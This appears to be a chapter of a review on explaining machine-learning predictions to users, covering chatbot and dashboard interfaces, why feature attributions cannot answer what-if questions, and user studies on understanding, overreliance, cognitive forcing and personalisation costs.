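Free text lets users ask any question, but the system has to work out what they mean, which takes time and can go wrong. Labarta and colleagues cite research on human-computer interaction that puts the longest delay that won't interrupt a user's train of thought at about one second. Barbu and colleagues report response times for two of the language models they tried in their heart-disease assistant. The faster one had a median of 2.0 seconds and once took 32.7 seconds.

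### From a typed question to an answer

The heart-disease assistant uses function calling, in which a language model picks an operation from a list and other software carries it out. Suppose the diabetes tool had the same design and a user typed "What if I stopped smoking?"

1. The server sends the question to a language model, along with part of the earlier conversation and a list of functions. Each entry gives the function's name, when to use it, and which arguments (the details it needs) to supply. The heart-disease version has 20 functions.
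2. The language model chooses a what-if function and fills in the arguments: this user's record, with "current smoker" set to "no". It also writes a sentence telling the user what the system is about to do.
3. The server runs the function. It copies the record, changes the entry for smoking, and has the predictive model calculate a new estimate.
4. The interface puts the result into a fixed template, such as "Estimate with this change: 21%. Current estimate: 31%."

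The language model only interprets the question, and the predictive model calculates both percentages. Interpretation still matters, though. If the tool distinguished former smokers from people who had never smoked, the language model would have to classify someone who had "stopped" as a former smoker.

Earlier systems needed a parser trained for the purpose. In *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022) used the language model T5 to translate each question into a small programming language. To train it for a new dataset, their software filled question templates with the names of the inputs, which typically produced 20,000 to 40,000 pairs of questions and translations. As T5 wrote a translation, the software blocked any word that would break the grammar, so the system could always run the resulting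 command, though it was often the wrong one. The best version translated exactly right 76.8% of test questions about diabetes, 66.4% about reoffending and 63.5% about credit. For diabetes questions whose structure was missing from the training data, the figure fell to 51.2%.

Function calling needs no such training, because a general language model can read the function descriptions. Barbu and colleagues tested six language models on 343 conversation turns, and the models handled between 72% and 90% correctly. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which they later used in their user study, handled 87% correctly overall but only 13% of the 15 requests that conflicted with earlier parts of the conversation. Other errors may give users a correct answer to a question they did not ask. Two of the other models silently picked patient 0 or patient 1 when the question named no patient, and some models treated questions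 about treatment as requests for data and ran explanations of the prediction.

In the heart-disease assistant, the language model never receives the results. Barbu and colleagues chose this design mainly for privacy, since an outside company runs the language model and the results could reveal a patient's health data. The company still receives the user's question, including any medical history typed into it. The design also prevents the language model from misreporting the results. Users can see which functions ran and can rephrase the question if the system misinterpreted it.

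The drawback is that the language model can't detect a wrong result or explain a table in words. One participant asked for the single most important factor in a prediction and complained about getting a ranked table.

By contrast, the language model in *SimXAI* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) selects functions, then also reads the result and writes the answer. In two sets of test questions, 93.6% and 91.5% of its answers were faithful to the function's output, so about one in 13 distorted the output or added something it did not support. Even a faithful answer can misrepresent the predictive model, because the function itself may return a misleading attribution.

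TalkToModel had a partial check for this second problem. It ran several attribution methods, made small random changes to the inputs each method ranked highest, and measured how much the prediction changed. It then showed the explanation whose top inputs changed the prediction most. This partly meets the request for accurate explanations, but the best of the available methods may still be inaccurate.

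### Why an attribution cannot answer a what-if question

The diabetes user could try to work out the answer instead of asking. Smoking adds 5 points to an estimate of 31%, so the estimate without smoking should be 26%, but the tool in the example gives 21%.

Subtraction would fail even if the model added the same number of points for every user who smokes. Suppose one in five of the tool's users smoke. SHAP starts from the average prediction of 12%, which then already includes a fifth of the effect of smoking. Learning that this user smokes adds the other four-fifths. If that addition is 5 points, the whole effect is 6.25 points, and the estimate for an otherwise identical non-smoker would be 24.75%.

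Most models do more than add. Suppose this one treats smoking as more dangerous in people who are older and heavier. The step for smoking then grows as SHAP reveals more about this user:

| When SHAP reveals that the user smokes | Average step |
|---|---:|
| First, with nothing else known | +2 |
| Second | +4 |
| Third | +6 |
| Last, with weight, age and exercise known | +8 |
| Average over all orders | +5 |

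Only the last step, which raises the expected prediction from 23% to 31%, uses all the facts about this user. The 23% is an average over smokers and non-smokers with the same weight, age and exercise, not the figure for a non-smoker. A fifth of these people smoke and get 31%, and the others get 21%. Changing "current smoker" to "no" therefore lowers the estimate by 10 points, twice the share that the attribution gives to smoking. With another model, the drop could be smaller than 5 points. Users can't work out the drop from the attribution alone, so the tool has to run the model again with the changed input.

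The starting point depends on which group of people is chosen for comparison. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) shows that this choice determines whether the shares can be read counterfactually, and proposes a version of SHAP that compares the user with counterfactual cases. If the diabetes tool compared this user only with an identical non-smoker, smoking would get the full 10 points and the other inputs nothing. That would answer the question about smoking but no longer explain why the estimate is above average.

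A counterfactual identifies inputs to change without ranking them, as *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) explains. It doesn't divide the prediction among the inputs.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) formally defines what-if questions. For a model *f* and a person's inputs *x*, the answer is the value of *f* as one input varies within a set distance of its current value. For an input such as weight, the answer is a curve. The estimate might barely change between 98 and 92 kilograms and then drop sharply, which the single figure of +9 cannot show.

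Running the model again has limits too. The 21% is the tool's estimate for a person who differs from this user only in smoking, but someone who quits may also gain weight. The changed record may also be too unusual for a reliable estimate, which Ngai and colleagues suspected was a problem in their diabetes interface.

### Finding answers by conversation

Conversational interfaces have done best in tests where people had to look up facts about a model. Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel with a dashboard of tabs and charts that had similar functions. The participants were 45 healthcare workers, most with no experience of machine learning, and 13 people trained in it. Each participant answered five multiple-choice questions about a diabetes model with each interface, such as whether glucose mattered more than age for one patient's prediction. They could also say that they couldn't find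 the answer.

Healthcare workers using TalkToModel, a conversational interface, answered 86.2% of the questions and got 91.8% of those right. With the dashboard, they answered 74.7% and got 66.1% of those right. They therefore answered about 79% of all questions correctly with TalkToModel and 49% with the dashboard. Across all participants, the median time per question was 76.3 seconds with TalkToModel and 158.8 seconds with the dashboard. Nearly half of the healthcare workers' mistakes on the dashboard came from two questions about the most important inputs for an individual prediction. To answer these, they had to open the right tab, select the patient and rank the inputs, which TalkToModel did not require.

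Every answer the trained experts gave with TalkToModel was correct, compared with 62.5% of their answers with the dashboard. But only 53.8% said they would be more likely to use TalkToModel than the dashboard. One said they would "almost always rather look at the data" themselves.

Nguyen and colleagues then built SimXAI, which keeps TalkToModel's explanations and predictive model but replaces its parser and templates with a language model that calls functions. Thirty laypeople used both systems to answer questions about the diabetes data, some of which needed several turns of conversation. They answered 92.1% correctly with SimXAI and 59.0% with TalkToModel, and needed about half as many turns per correct answer (1.32 instead of 2.70). Since the explanations were the same, the gain must have come from how the system understood questions and worded answers. TalkToModel scored lower here than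 in its own test, perhaps because of the harder questions or the different participants.

In October 2026, Barbu and colleagues compared their heart-disease assistant with a dashboard that offered the same explanations. They recruited ten people with healthcare backgrounds but excluded five whose answers showed signs of AI use or other misconduct to get the payment. The remaining five completed six tasks with each interface. Asked which input had contributed most to one patient's prediction, four of the five answered correctly using the assistant. For a similar question on the dashboard, all five instead named the input that mattered most to the model overall. The dashboard showed the local and global charts side by side, and two participants said they could not tell which one applied.

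The assistant had a median advantage of two points on a five-point scale for each of ease of use, clarity and perceived understanding. There was no median difference in trust or willingness to use the interface in future. The participant with the most clinical experience rated both interfaces the same on every measure. Five participants are enough to show that a problem exists, but the size of these differences could easily change with five more.

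When asked to describe the model behind the predictions, one participant in the study named Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the language model that ran the chat. The predictions came from a decision tree, a set of yes-or-no questions about the patient. A dashboard is unlikely to cause this confusion. Someone who confuses the two models may trust or distrust a diagnosis for bad reasons, such as that the chatbot writes well or that chatbots make things up. An interface could reduce the confusion by labelling every result with the model that produced it.

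Barbu and colleagues interviewed three of the five participants. All three wanted both interfaces combined, but nobody has tested the combination with them. One suggested a chat panel inside the dashboard, and another suggested charts inside the chat. The third added that a dashboard looks more professional in a clinic.

### Making better decisions

In these tests, participants could get the answers from the interface. Making a decision with an AI system is harder, because the user also has to recognise when the system is wrong.

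In a study by He and colleagues, 306 people each judged ten loan applications. Participants first decided alone, then saw the AI's advice and could change their minds. The AI was right 70% of the time. One group saw only the advice. The others could also explore explanations through a dashboard, the menu-driven chatbot, a version of that chatbot that referred to the reasons participants had given for their first decision, or a free-text chatbot built on GPT-4.

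The table shows the average time each group spent on the study and how often its final decisions were right. It also shows how often people who were initially wrong switched to the AI's advice when it was right, and how often people who were initially right kept their decision when the AI was wrong.

| Interface | Minutes | Correct decisions | Switched to correct advice | Resisted wrong advice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
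| Advice only | 22 | 62% | 35% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 34 | 65% | 50% | 29% |
| Menu chatbot | 52 | 67% | 60% | 23% |
| Menu chatbot using people's reasons | 45 | 64% | 52% | 26% |
| Free-text chatbot | 62 | 63% | 48% | 11% |

Every interface with explanations, whether dashboard or chatbot, led to overreliance by making people worse at resisting wrong advice. This effect was significantly stronger with the free-text chatbot than with the dashboard. The groups did not differ significantly in how many decisions they got right, and on average all of them did worse than the AI would have done alone. The free-text group spent almost three times as long on the study as the people who saw only the advice, but was about as accurate.

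The paper's statistical tests give little support to its abstract's claim that the conversational interface can bring better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard. Ratings of understanding did not differ significantly between the dashboard and the menu chatbots. The menu chatbots scored slightly higher than the dashboard on one of three trust scales, which measured how understandable and predictable the system seemed, but that difference was not significant either.

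People scored significantly lower on the one objective measure of understanding with the free-text chatbot than with any other interface that gave explanations. The measure compares the three inputs people said had influenced their decision with the inputs that mattered most to the AI. It is an odd test of understanding, because someone could know what the AI relied on and still decide on other grounds. The result for wrong advice is more worrying, because it shows what people did.

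A fluent answer may make users feel that they understand the system better than they do, which is how He and colleagues explain the overreliance. The study cannot confirm this because participants did not have to test their understanding before they decided.

### What people retain

Users may also need to remember what they learned once the chatbot is no longer available. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, May 2026) compared a chatbot with a fixed page of questions and answers. The 42 participants predicted hourly bike rentals with help from a model that the researchers had deliberately trained on too little data. The model made some implausible predictions, such as higher demand in strong wind, which people could spot using common sense and the charts.

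Participants practised on 16 cases, half of which the model got badly wrong, and learned the true number of rentals after each one. During practice, one group could question a chatbot and the other could read the fixed page. The researchers then took both away, gave everyone new cases, and asked how the model worked and where it went wrong.

| Measure | Chatbot | Fixed page |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average error in predicted rentals | 100.7 | 97.9 |
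| Correct answers about how the model works | 50% | 47% |
| Correct answers about where it goes wrong | 34% | 31% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Both groups predicted better than the model, whose average error was 120.6, and scored above chance on the questions. With about 20 people per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. Kruschel and colleagues expect a much larger sample to change little because the effect they observed was small, but an estimate from so few people is imprecise.

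The comparison was demanding for the chatbot because the researchers had written the fixed page around common questions from a pretest and the topics the chatbot was meant to cover. The page therefore probably answered most of what people wanted to know. Participants also made only modest use of the help. Since everyone had some form of help, the experiment cannot show whether either form improved on the charts alone. But when users of a health tool have a few predictable questions, a well-written page may help them as much as a chatbot, without the risk of a made-up answer.

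### Users who do not know what to ask

A text box does little for users who can't think of a question. Some of the people who voted on the job-seeker system felt they were missing something but could not say what. Designers usually respond by suggesting questions. The free-text chatbot in the loan study displayed five suggestions, and the heart-disease assistant uses a second language-model agent to suggest new questions during the conversation.

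In *Tell me more*, Wijekoon, Corsar and colleagues (2024) tested follow-up suggestions that depend on the explanation the user has just seen. Participants imagined they had applied for a loan and picked questions from a menu. In one group, each question led to a single explanation. In the other, participants could then ask for more information to complete the explanation, a different explanation to replace it, or an additional one to check it. For example, someone who had seen which changes would lead to approval could check this against similar past applications.

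The 29 people who were offered follow-ups gave more positive satisfaction ratings than the 25 who were not. They also spent longer on the study, an average of 18 minutes rather than 12.5. One participant liked the suggestions "especially with deciding which steps I could take next". More people in the follow-up group explored only two of the three topics, perhaps because the follow-ups had already answered enough.

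The follow-ups may not be the only reason the group that received them was more satisfied. That group also got a written description with every explanation, while people in the other group complained that their explanations were too technical and asked for more text. A plain description alone might have pleased them just as much. Wijekoon and colleagues did not test what either group had understood.

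Suggested questions, like question banks, can also steer what people ask. If the diabetes tool only suggests questions about weight and smoking, a user who takes steroid tablets may not think to ask whether the estimate applies to them. The tool could also suggest "When should I not rely on this estimate?"

### Answers that the explanation does not contain

Some people don't ask follow-up questions because they believe they already have the answer. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) studied how this happens by interviewing nine people with no training in machine learning. Participants looked at explanations of a model's score for a credit-card customer who wanted a higher limit. The explanations were a feature attribution, a counterfactual, and a set of curves that each showed how the score would change if one input varied and the rest stayed the same.

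For each explanation, the researchers asked participants which inputs had mattered most, whether a particular input had raised or lowered the score, what would happen if it increased, and what the customer could change to reach a certain score. No explanation could answer all four questions. Participants mostly read the explanations correctly when they contained the answer. When the answer was missing, participants seldom noticed, and they worked one out from their own assumptions.

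Four of the nine participants thought the attribution showed what would happen if an input changed. One reasoned that three inputs had contributed negatively, "so their values were low and we need to increase them". Seven assumed that the inputs in the counterfactual must be the most important ones, although it only lists a small set of changes that would be enough to alter the output. All nine judged importance from the shape of the curves.

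Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky" because they hide details of the method that readers need to interpret them correctly. The attribution looks complete to someone who doesn't know that it starts from an average.

Giving participants more explanations did not reliably help. When they saw all three explanations on one dashboard, many stuck with a favourite and used the others to confirm what they already believed. An ordinary chatbot, which answered each question with a suitable explanation, often failed to correct the original mistake. One participant read about attributions but still thought that the inputs in the counterfactual were the important ones; the chatbot had given the right information but had not said what was wrong with the earlier conclusion.

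The researchers therefore built a chatbot, the Explanation Navigator, that checks each question against the explanation on the screen. It has a set of notes on what each type of explanation is for, how it works and what nobody can conclude from it. If the explanation can't answer the question, the chatbot first tells the user why, then shows one that can. For the diabetes tool, a reply to someone who expects 26% after quitting might read:

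> The 5 points for smoking compare you with an average across all users, including smokers. The points do not show what would happen if you stopped. When the tool changes "current smoker" to "no" and keeps your other details the same, its estimate is 21%.

A September 2026 test with 316 people separated the two parts of this remedy. Participants saw either attributions or curves. One group had only the explanation and a short note on what it showed. Another had a chatbot that pointed out when a question went beyond the explanation but did not answer it. The third had the full Navigator. After practising on two customers, everyone answered ten questions about two new customers without the chatbot. The correct answer to six of them was "cannot tell from this explanation".

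| Help during practice | Attributions: answerable questions | Attributions: unanswerable questions | Curves: unanswerable questions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Explanation and note only | 67.6% | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that pointed out limits | 79.2% | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Full Navigator | 80.4% | 65.7% | 60.6% |

Pointing out the limits helped, and adding a suitable explanation helped more. Those who saw attributions also did better on the questions that had an answer, so people had not simply learned to answer "cannot tell" every time. Unlike with the bike-rental chatbot, people could still use what they had learned from this one when they no longer had it. It was built to correct a particular mistake, and the test covered that same mistake.

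The groups with a chatbot also had more practice. They had to ask at least five questions about each of the two customers and spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for the group without a chatbot. Some of their advantage may have come from looking at the explanations for longer. That cannot explain the difference between the two chatbot groups, which spent nearly the same time. The test did not include an ordinary chatbot, so the only evidence that one would do worse comes from the nine interviews.

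Users' ratings did not reflect most of the improvement in understanding. The three groups did not differ significantly in how easy they found the explanations to understand. The group whose chatbot only pointed out limits rated the attributions as less detailed than the group with no chatbot did, even though both groups saw the same attributions and the chatbot group understood them better. The full Navigator did not lower ratings of detail in this way. Users may more readily accept being told that an explanation can't answer their question if an answer follows.

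A language model classified 77.5% of the questions people typed in the conversations as going beyond the explanation in front of them. When people saw attributions, the most common of these questions was what the customer should change. Even after practising with the full Navigator, people who saw attributions gave a definite answer to about a third of the questions that had no definite answer.

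## Where the requirements conflict

The chatbots that helped people learn to read attributions correctly also took up more of their time. Layered explanations ease the conflict between simplicity and detail, but personalisation, interaction and explanation itself can slow users down, reduce their privacy or make the interface harder to use. Designs that help people catch an AI's mistakes can also be harder to use.

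### Personalisation and time

Personalisation can take users more time than it saves. Suppose new users of a health app spend four minutes answering questions about their knowledge, purpose and preferred format, and the adapted explanations then take 15 seconds less to read than the standard ones. Users make up the four minutes after 16 readings (240 seconds ÷ 15 seconds), which takes just over two weeks at one explanation a day. A loan applicant who answered similar questions but read only one explanation would spend 3 minutes and 45 seconds more than without personalisation.

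The result depends heavily on how much time each reading saves. If it is only 5 seconds, users need 48 readings to recover the four minutes, and many may have stopped using the app by then. The calculation also leaves out understanding. An adapted explanation that prevents a serious misreading could be worth the four minutes the first time it is read.

*Not all users are the same* (Soni, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2021) measured the time saved in an experiment with 40 people. Each participant read one of five descriptions of a rescue robot's task, all with some facts wrong. In one, refuelling was pointless and the robot could break down in a puddle, so sensible steps looked like mistakes. Participants then followed the robot's plan and marked each step as expected or unexpected. The robot sent short messages to correct their false beliefs. For half of the participants, it used their answers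 to infer which description they had read and chose its messages accordingly. The other half received messages meant to make the plan understandable whichever description they had read.

People with personalised explanations finished in 100.85 seconds on average, compared with 120.48 for the others (p = 0.04). They also found fewer steps unexpected at the end (0.65 versus 1.45) and scored higher on a four-point quiz about the task (3.45 versus 2.6). The evidence is modest, with only 20 people in each group. None of the three outcomes tested would remain statistically significant after a standard correction for multiple tests, though all favoured personalisation.

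The saving of nearly 20 seconds also excludes the time needed for set-up. The researchers had trained the system on about 1,000 answers from each of 15 simulated observers. At five seconds each, real people would have needed almost 21 hours to supply those 15,000 answers, which is the time saved over about 3,800 sessions. A company with a million users could make up that time quickly, but a single hospital ward might not. Participants' own answers took no extra time because marking the steps was their task, but people reading a diabetes estimate don't normally mark which lines surprise them.

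In *Selective Explanations* (2023), people who gave input to tailor the explanations felt they understood the AI better and found it more useful than people with untailored explanations did. But giving the input added to their workload, and their decisions were not significantly more accurate. They worked somewhat faster, but that difference was not statistically significant either.

A designer can shorten the set-up by asking only the question that matters most. If one 15-second question saves 7.5 seconds per reading, half the original saving, the user recovers the time after two readings. The app could also start with a standard explanation and save the user's choice when they switch to another format.

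### Interaction and time

Interactive explanations take time at each use because people have to try things out. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, measured both the benefit and the time required with 199 people recruited online. Participants studied an algorithm that used 15 inputs, such as test scores, to sort applicants for a master's programme into four groups, from "strong reject" to "strong accept".

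Some participants could change an applicant's details and watch the decision change, while others browsed a fixed set of applicants. Half of each group also saw a chart breaking the decision down by input. A control group saw only a list of the inputs. Everyone then answered 12 questions about the algorithm. In some questions, the researchers hid the input's name and asked what would happen if "Unnamed Attribute 1" rose from 40 to 70, so people could not rely on a general belief that, for example, better grades help.

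The averages below come from the paper's statistical models. Time includes both using the interface and answering the questions.

| Interface | Correct answers (of 12) | Self-rated understanding (1–7) | Minutes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| List of inputs only | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| Fixed applicants | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| Fixed applicants and breakdown | 6.0 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| Adjustable inputs | 6.9 | 5.3 | 10.0 |
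| Adjustable inputs and breakdown | 7.5 | 5.4 | 11.9 |

Cheng and colleagues report that people using interactive explanations gave about two more correct answers than those using static ones and took 4.75 minutes longer, but their static group appears to include the control group. Compared with only the matching static versions, the interactive ones led to 1.5 to 1.8 more correct answers and took a little over four minutes longer. Trust did not differ significantly between any of the groups.

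Compared with the control group, each additional correct answer took about two to two and a half extra minutes in all four versions. Adjustable inputs may therefore have helped mainly by getting people to study the algorithm for longer. If so, a designer could not remove the delay without losing the benefit. An experiment that gave every group the same time would help settle this. Participants also earned a bonus for correct answers, an incentive to keep exploring that users at home would not have.

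In later research, the evidence that interactive explanations take longer is more consistent than the evidence that they improve understanding. *On Selective, Mutable and Dialogic XAI*, a review of 48 studies, found that interactive explanations took longer but improved perceived usefulness and the joint performance of people and AI. Results for mental effort and overconfidence conflicted. The bike-rental experiment found no significant advantage for a chatbot over a fixed page. Users seem willing to spend the extra time, at least in principle, since participants in the stress-app survey said they would spend longer on an explanation they could interact with.

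More interaction does not necessarily improve understanding. In *ReLay* (2026), 50 people read plain-language summaries of research abstracts, first as fixed text and then in an interactive version. They sent an average of 3.5 messages per abstract, but those who sent more did not gain detectably more comprehension (a correlation of 0.14). People may send more messages because they are interested or because they are lost, so the number of messages is a poor measure of whether a conversation helps.

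The kind of interaction also affects whether users feel overwhelmed. *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) compared ways of exploring explanations of image recognition. Twelve participants said filtering made an explanation less overwhelming because they could control how much they saw. Twelve found it overwhelming to edit the image, which changed both the prediction and the explanation. Yet some participants used these edits to test what a confusing explanation meant, and six arrived at a more accurate interpretation. A designer could put the filter on the main screen and offer the editing tool to people who want to test their interpretation.

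### Personalisation, privacy and comparison

The diabetes tool needs a user's age and weight to estimate their risk. Tailoring the explanation requires further information, such as whether they struggle with percentages. Personalisation therefore creates extra records, which could embarrass users or interest an insurer. Free-text questions can create similar records.

An explanation can also reveal information about someone else. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that suggests changes to a hospital's shift plan. Participants wanted such a system to consider individual staff members' wishes. If it did, and a nurse asked why she had a late shift, the most informative answer might be that a colleague has a medical appointment. A vaguer answer, such as "another member of staff was unavailable", would protect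 the colleague's privacy but make it harder for the nurse to judge whether the decision was fair.

Personalisation can also make explanations harder to compare. A bank might refuse loans to two people with identical records. One asks what she could change, so her explanation says that a lower credit-card balance would have helped. The other wants to check for errors and gets a list of his details with his income at the top. Both explanations may be faithful, but the applicants could easily conclude that the bank judged them by different standards. If the bank had treated them differently, the two formats would make this harder to detect.

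Explanations limited to what users can change can also hide factors the model used. In the law-school example from Wachter and colleagues, leaving out everything a student can't change would have produced more practical advice but hidden the evidence that the model used race.

A designer can avoid much of this by giving everyone the same core explanation, with the same inputs, order and comparison group, and adapting only what follows. A button could show the standard version at any time. Reading preferences can stay on the user's device, and the tool can delete answers it needs only once. These measures limit personalisation, because the core explanation will be too long for some readers and too technical for others. None of the trials of personalised explanations described earlier measured whether people could still compare their results, so it is unclear how much harder personalisation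 makes this in practice.

### Explanations and usability

An explanation can make software easier or harder to use. Chazette and Schneider (2020), in *Explainability as a non-functional requirement*, surveyed 107 people about explanations in everyday software, 90 of them in Brazil and 17 in Germany. They asked for up to three advantages and three disadvantages of explanations, then sorted the answers into themes, several of which appeared as both advantages and disadvantages.

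| Theme | Remarks naming it as an advantage | Remarks naming it as a disadvantage |
|---|---:|---:|
| Understanding the system | 47 | 24 |
| Using the system | 25 | 28 |
| Time | 12 | 16 |
| Feeling in control | 9 | 11 |

The most common disadvantage, with 48 remarks, was unnecessary information. The survey can't show whether people thought the advantages outweighed the disadvantages, because everyone was asked for both. It does show that a general question such as "Do you want explanations?" is of little use, because the same person might welcome an explanation that prevents a wrong turn and resent one that covers the map.

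Chazette and Schneider asked people how interested they would be in an explanation when a navigation system suggests an unfamiliar route for a familiar journey. Of the 20 people who used a built-in car system, 19 were interested or extremely interested, compared with 72 of the 107 who used a smartphone on foot or public transport. The group of drivers is small, but their answers fit the researchers' suggestion that drivers want an explanation more urgently because they have less time to decide. Drivers are also the least able to read one, so a message such as "Accident on your usual road" could give the reason immediately and leave the details until the car has stopped.

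Two-thirds of respondents (66.4%) wanted explanations only on demand, and 28% only when something exceptional happened. On-demand explanations keep the screen clear, but users may not find them, as happened with the extra information about search results. The system must also be able to explain much of its behaviour. Explaining only exceptional events takes less work, but the system has to recognise what will surprise the user.

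Chazette and Schneider argue that established usability principles can prevent most of the drawbacks. Designers should show only what users need, when they need it, in language they know. The researchers matched these principles to the complaints but did not test a redesigned interface. The principles are sensible, but designers still have to find out which information a particular user needs. Respondents were comfortable with technology and had everyday applications in mind, so people with less experience may want more guidance.

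Adding an explanation can slow people down or save them time. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, AI-written text increased the median time on five of the seven chart pages but reduced it on the other two, by 29.3% for the chart about a job prediction. Time spent reading an explanation may partly replace time people would otherwise spend puzzling over the screen.

### Preference and performance

Cognitive forcing is meant to make people think before they accept an AI's answer. A system might have them decide first, delay its advice, or show the advice only when they request it. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, and *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) gives checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" as examples from those fields.

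*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested all three versions in an online experiment. The 199 participants analysed looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and chose a similar-tasting replacement with fewer. A simulated AI, which identified the right ingredient 75% of the time, gave advice and an explanation. Some participants saw both immediately. Others first had to click a button, wait 30 seconds, or make their own choice, which they could then revise. Another group had no AI.

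| Choice of ingredient to remove | No AI | Immediate advice | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct across all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance, but people still caught far fewer of the AI's errors than those who worked without the AI. The reduction was small and not statistically significant for the complete decision, including the replacement.

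The last row of the table shows a further drawback of cognitive forcing, which helped when the AI was wrong but barely changed accuracy across all questions. The AI was wrong a quarter of the time, so the averages imply that when it was right, people were correct about 72% of the time with immediate advice and about 67% with cognitive forcing. In 100 decisions, cognitive forcing would produce about five more correct answers when the AI was wrong and about four fewer when it was right.

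By this rough calculation, if the AI were right 95% of the time and people behaved the same way, cognitive forcing would gain one correct answer in 100 and lose nearly five. It would then be worthwhile only if the errors it prevented did much more harm than the ones it caused, or if the system could use it mainly on predictions likely to be wrong.

The experiment only partly supports the common claim that people dislike cognitive forcing. Participants rated these systems as more complex (2.95 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale), but their wish to use them often was not significantly lower (3.62 compared with 3.78). Only people with a high need for cognition liked them significantly less (3.44 compared with 3.75), even though such people enjoy mental effort.

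The paper also warns that cognitive forcing could widen inequalities because it mostly helped people with a high need for cognition, but the evidence for this is mixed. When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing raised the share who picked the right ingredient by 21 percentage points in this group and by 17 points among the others. The difference was clearer on the complete decision, where only the first group improved significantly.

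People who decide before seeing an AI's advice can still be misled by it. In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people answered 20 questions about meals for people with diabetes, giving their own answer before seeing the AI's. When they were initially right and the AI was wrong, they switched to a wrong answer in 94 of 203 cases. Since everyone answered first, the experiment can't show whether more people would have followed the wrong advice if they had seen it before answering.

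Chen and colleagues then gave each of six groups a different kind of help. Accuracy improved significantly when people saw how confident the AI was, but not when they were asked questions that prompted them to reflect. Each group had only 18 people, so the experiment may have missed an effect of the reflective questions. But the result gives designers a reason to try a simple confidence figure before a more demanding intervention.

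Results from other tasks also vary. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises a study of 373 people in which three types of cognitive forcing failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. It also describes five experiments, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, partial explanations reduced overreliance on incorrect suggestions when people looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected spelling and grammar. People can check such answers themselves, but they can't check a 31% risk of diabetes in the same way, though they can check whether the tool has the right weight and smoking status.

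The AI can also comment on the user's reasoning instead of recommending an answer. *AI help me think but for myself* compared the two approaches for investment decisions. Commenting led to slightly better outcomes and fitted better with people's existing thinking. Recommendations took less effort and offered more new ideas, so the better approach may depend on whether users lack ideas or need to examine the ones they have.

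### Explanations people value but may not use

In their nurse-scheduling study, Rollwagen and colleagues found a difference between valuing an explanation and acting on it. They recruited 16 hospital staff, including 12 ward managers or assistant managers who regularly planned shifts. Each participant reviewed six suggested shift-plan changes with explanations and six without. The explanations were very short, such as a statement that a change would reduce overstaffing.

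Participants mostly liked the explanations. Of 49 remarks about them, 32 were positive and 4 negative. But on average, people accepted 4.50 of the six suggestions with explanations and 4.44 without. Their average confidence in their decisions was 5.75 with explanations and 5.69 without, on a seven-point scale. Neither difference was statistically significant. A study of 16 people could miss a modest effect, although the observed differences were tiny.

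Eye-tracking glasses showed that the explanations changed where people looked. The median share of looking time spent on the advice rose from 18.8% to 23.7%, while the share spent on the shift plan fell from 71.2% to 63.5%. Average looking time across the advice, rule violations and plan was about 162 seconds in both cases. People therefore seem to have taken time from the plan to read the explanations, even though they needed the plan to check the advice.

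Rollwagen and colleagues suspect that the explanations reassured people without prompting them to evaluate the advice. This is plausible, but the acceptance figures can't confirm it because the study did not compare acceptance of good and bad suggestions. Looking less at the plan might also have been efficient if an explanation made the reason for a change clear. A follow-up could include some harmful suggestions and measure how often planners reject them.

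The same study tested forecasts of staffing needs with shaded bands showing their uncertainty. Confidence in decisions fell from 5.00 without the bands to 3.94 with them. Lower confidence would be useful if it reflected the real uncertainty, but many participants misread the bands. They thought the most uncertain day was where the band was highest, rather than where it was widest. One planner asked what to do with the uncertainty. Chen and colleagues' confidence figures may have worked better partly because a single number is easier to read, though the tasks and participants also differed.

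### Choosing between requirements

A designer can start with the stakes. If a misreading could cause harm that is hard to undo, the facts that prevent it should be visible to everyone, even if they make the explanation longer. The designer can then consider how often a person will read such explanations, which determines whether setting up personalisation is worth the effort. The time available before the user has to act limits how much interaction belongs on the first screen, and the rest can wait until after they have acted.

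A stress app that people check every day has low stakes if a wrong result leads only to an unnecessary breathing exercise. Users might spend ten seconds on each check but read hundreds of explanations a year. The rule favours a one-line explanation, with adjustable inputs available on demand. Personalisation is worth trying, preferably by asking one question at a time after the first week, once it is clear that the person is still using the app. A forced 30-second wait would take up far more time than preventing most errors would justify.

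The designer has to apply the rule to each type of prediction rather than once to the whole product, because the stakes can change from one prediction to the next. If the same app detects an unusual heart rhythm, its explanation should no longer be limited to what someone can read in ten seconds. It should include what the app measured, how reliable the measurement is and when to seek medical help.

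A refused loan is almost the opposite case. The applicant may read only one explanation, but has an evening to study it and possibly a home purchase at stake. Spending four minutes on set-up to save 15 seconds makes no sense here, but five extra minutes with adjustable inputs could be worthwhile. The explanation should have the same structure for every applicant and include inputs they can't change, so that they can compare results and spot possible discrimination. It also needs a way for them to correct wrong data.

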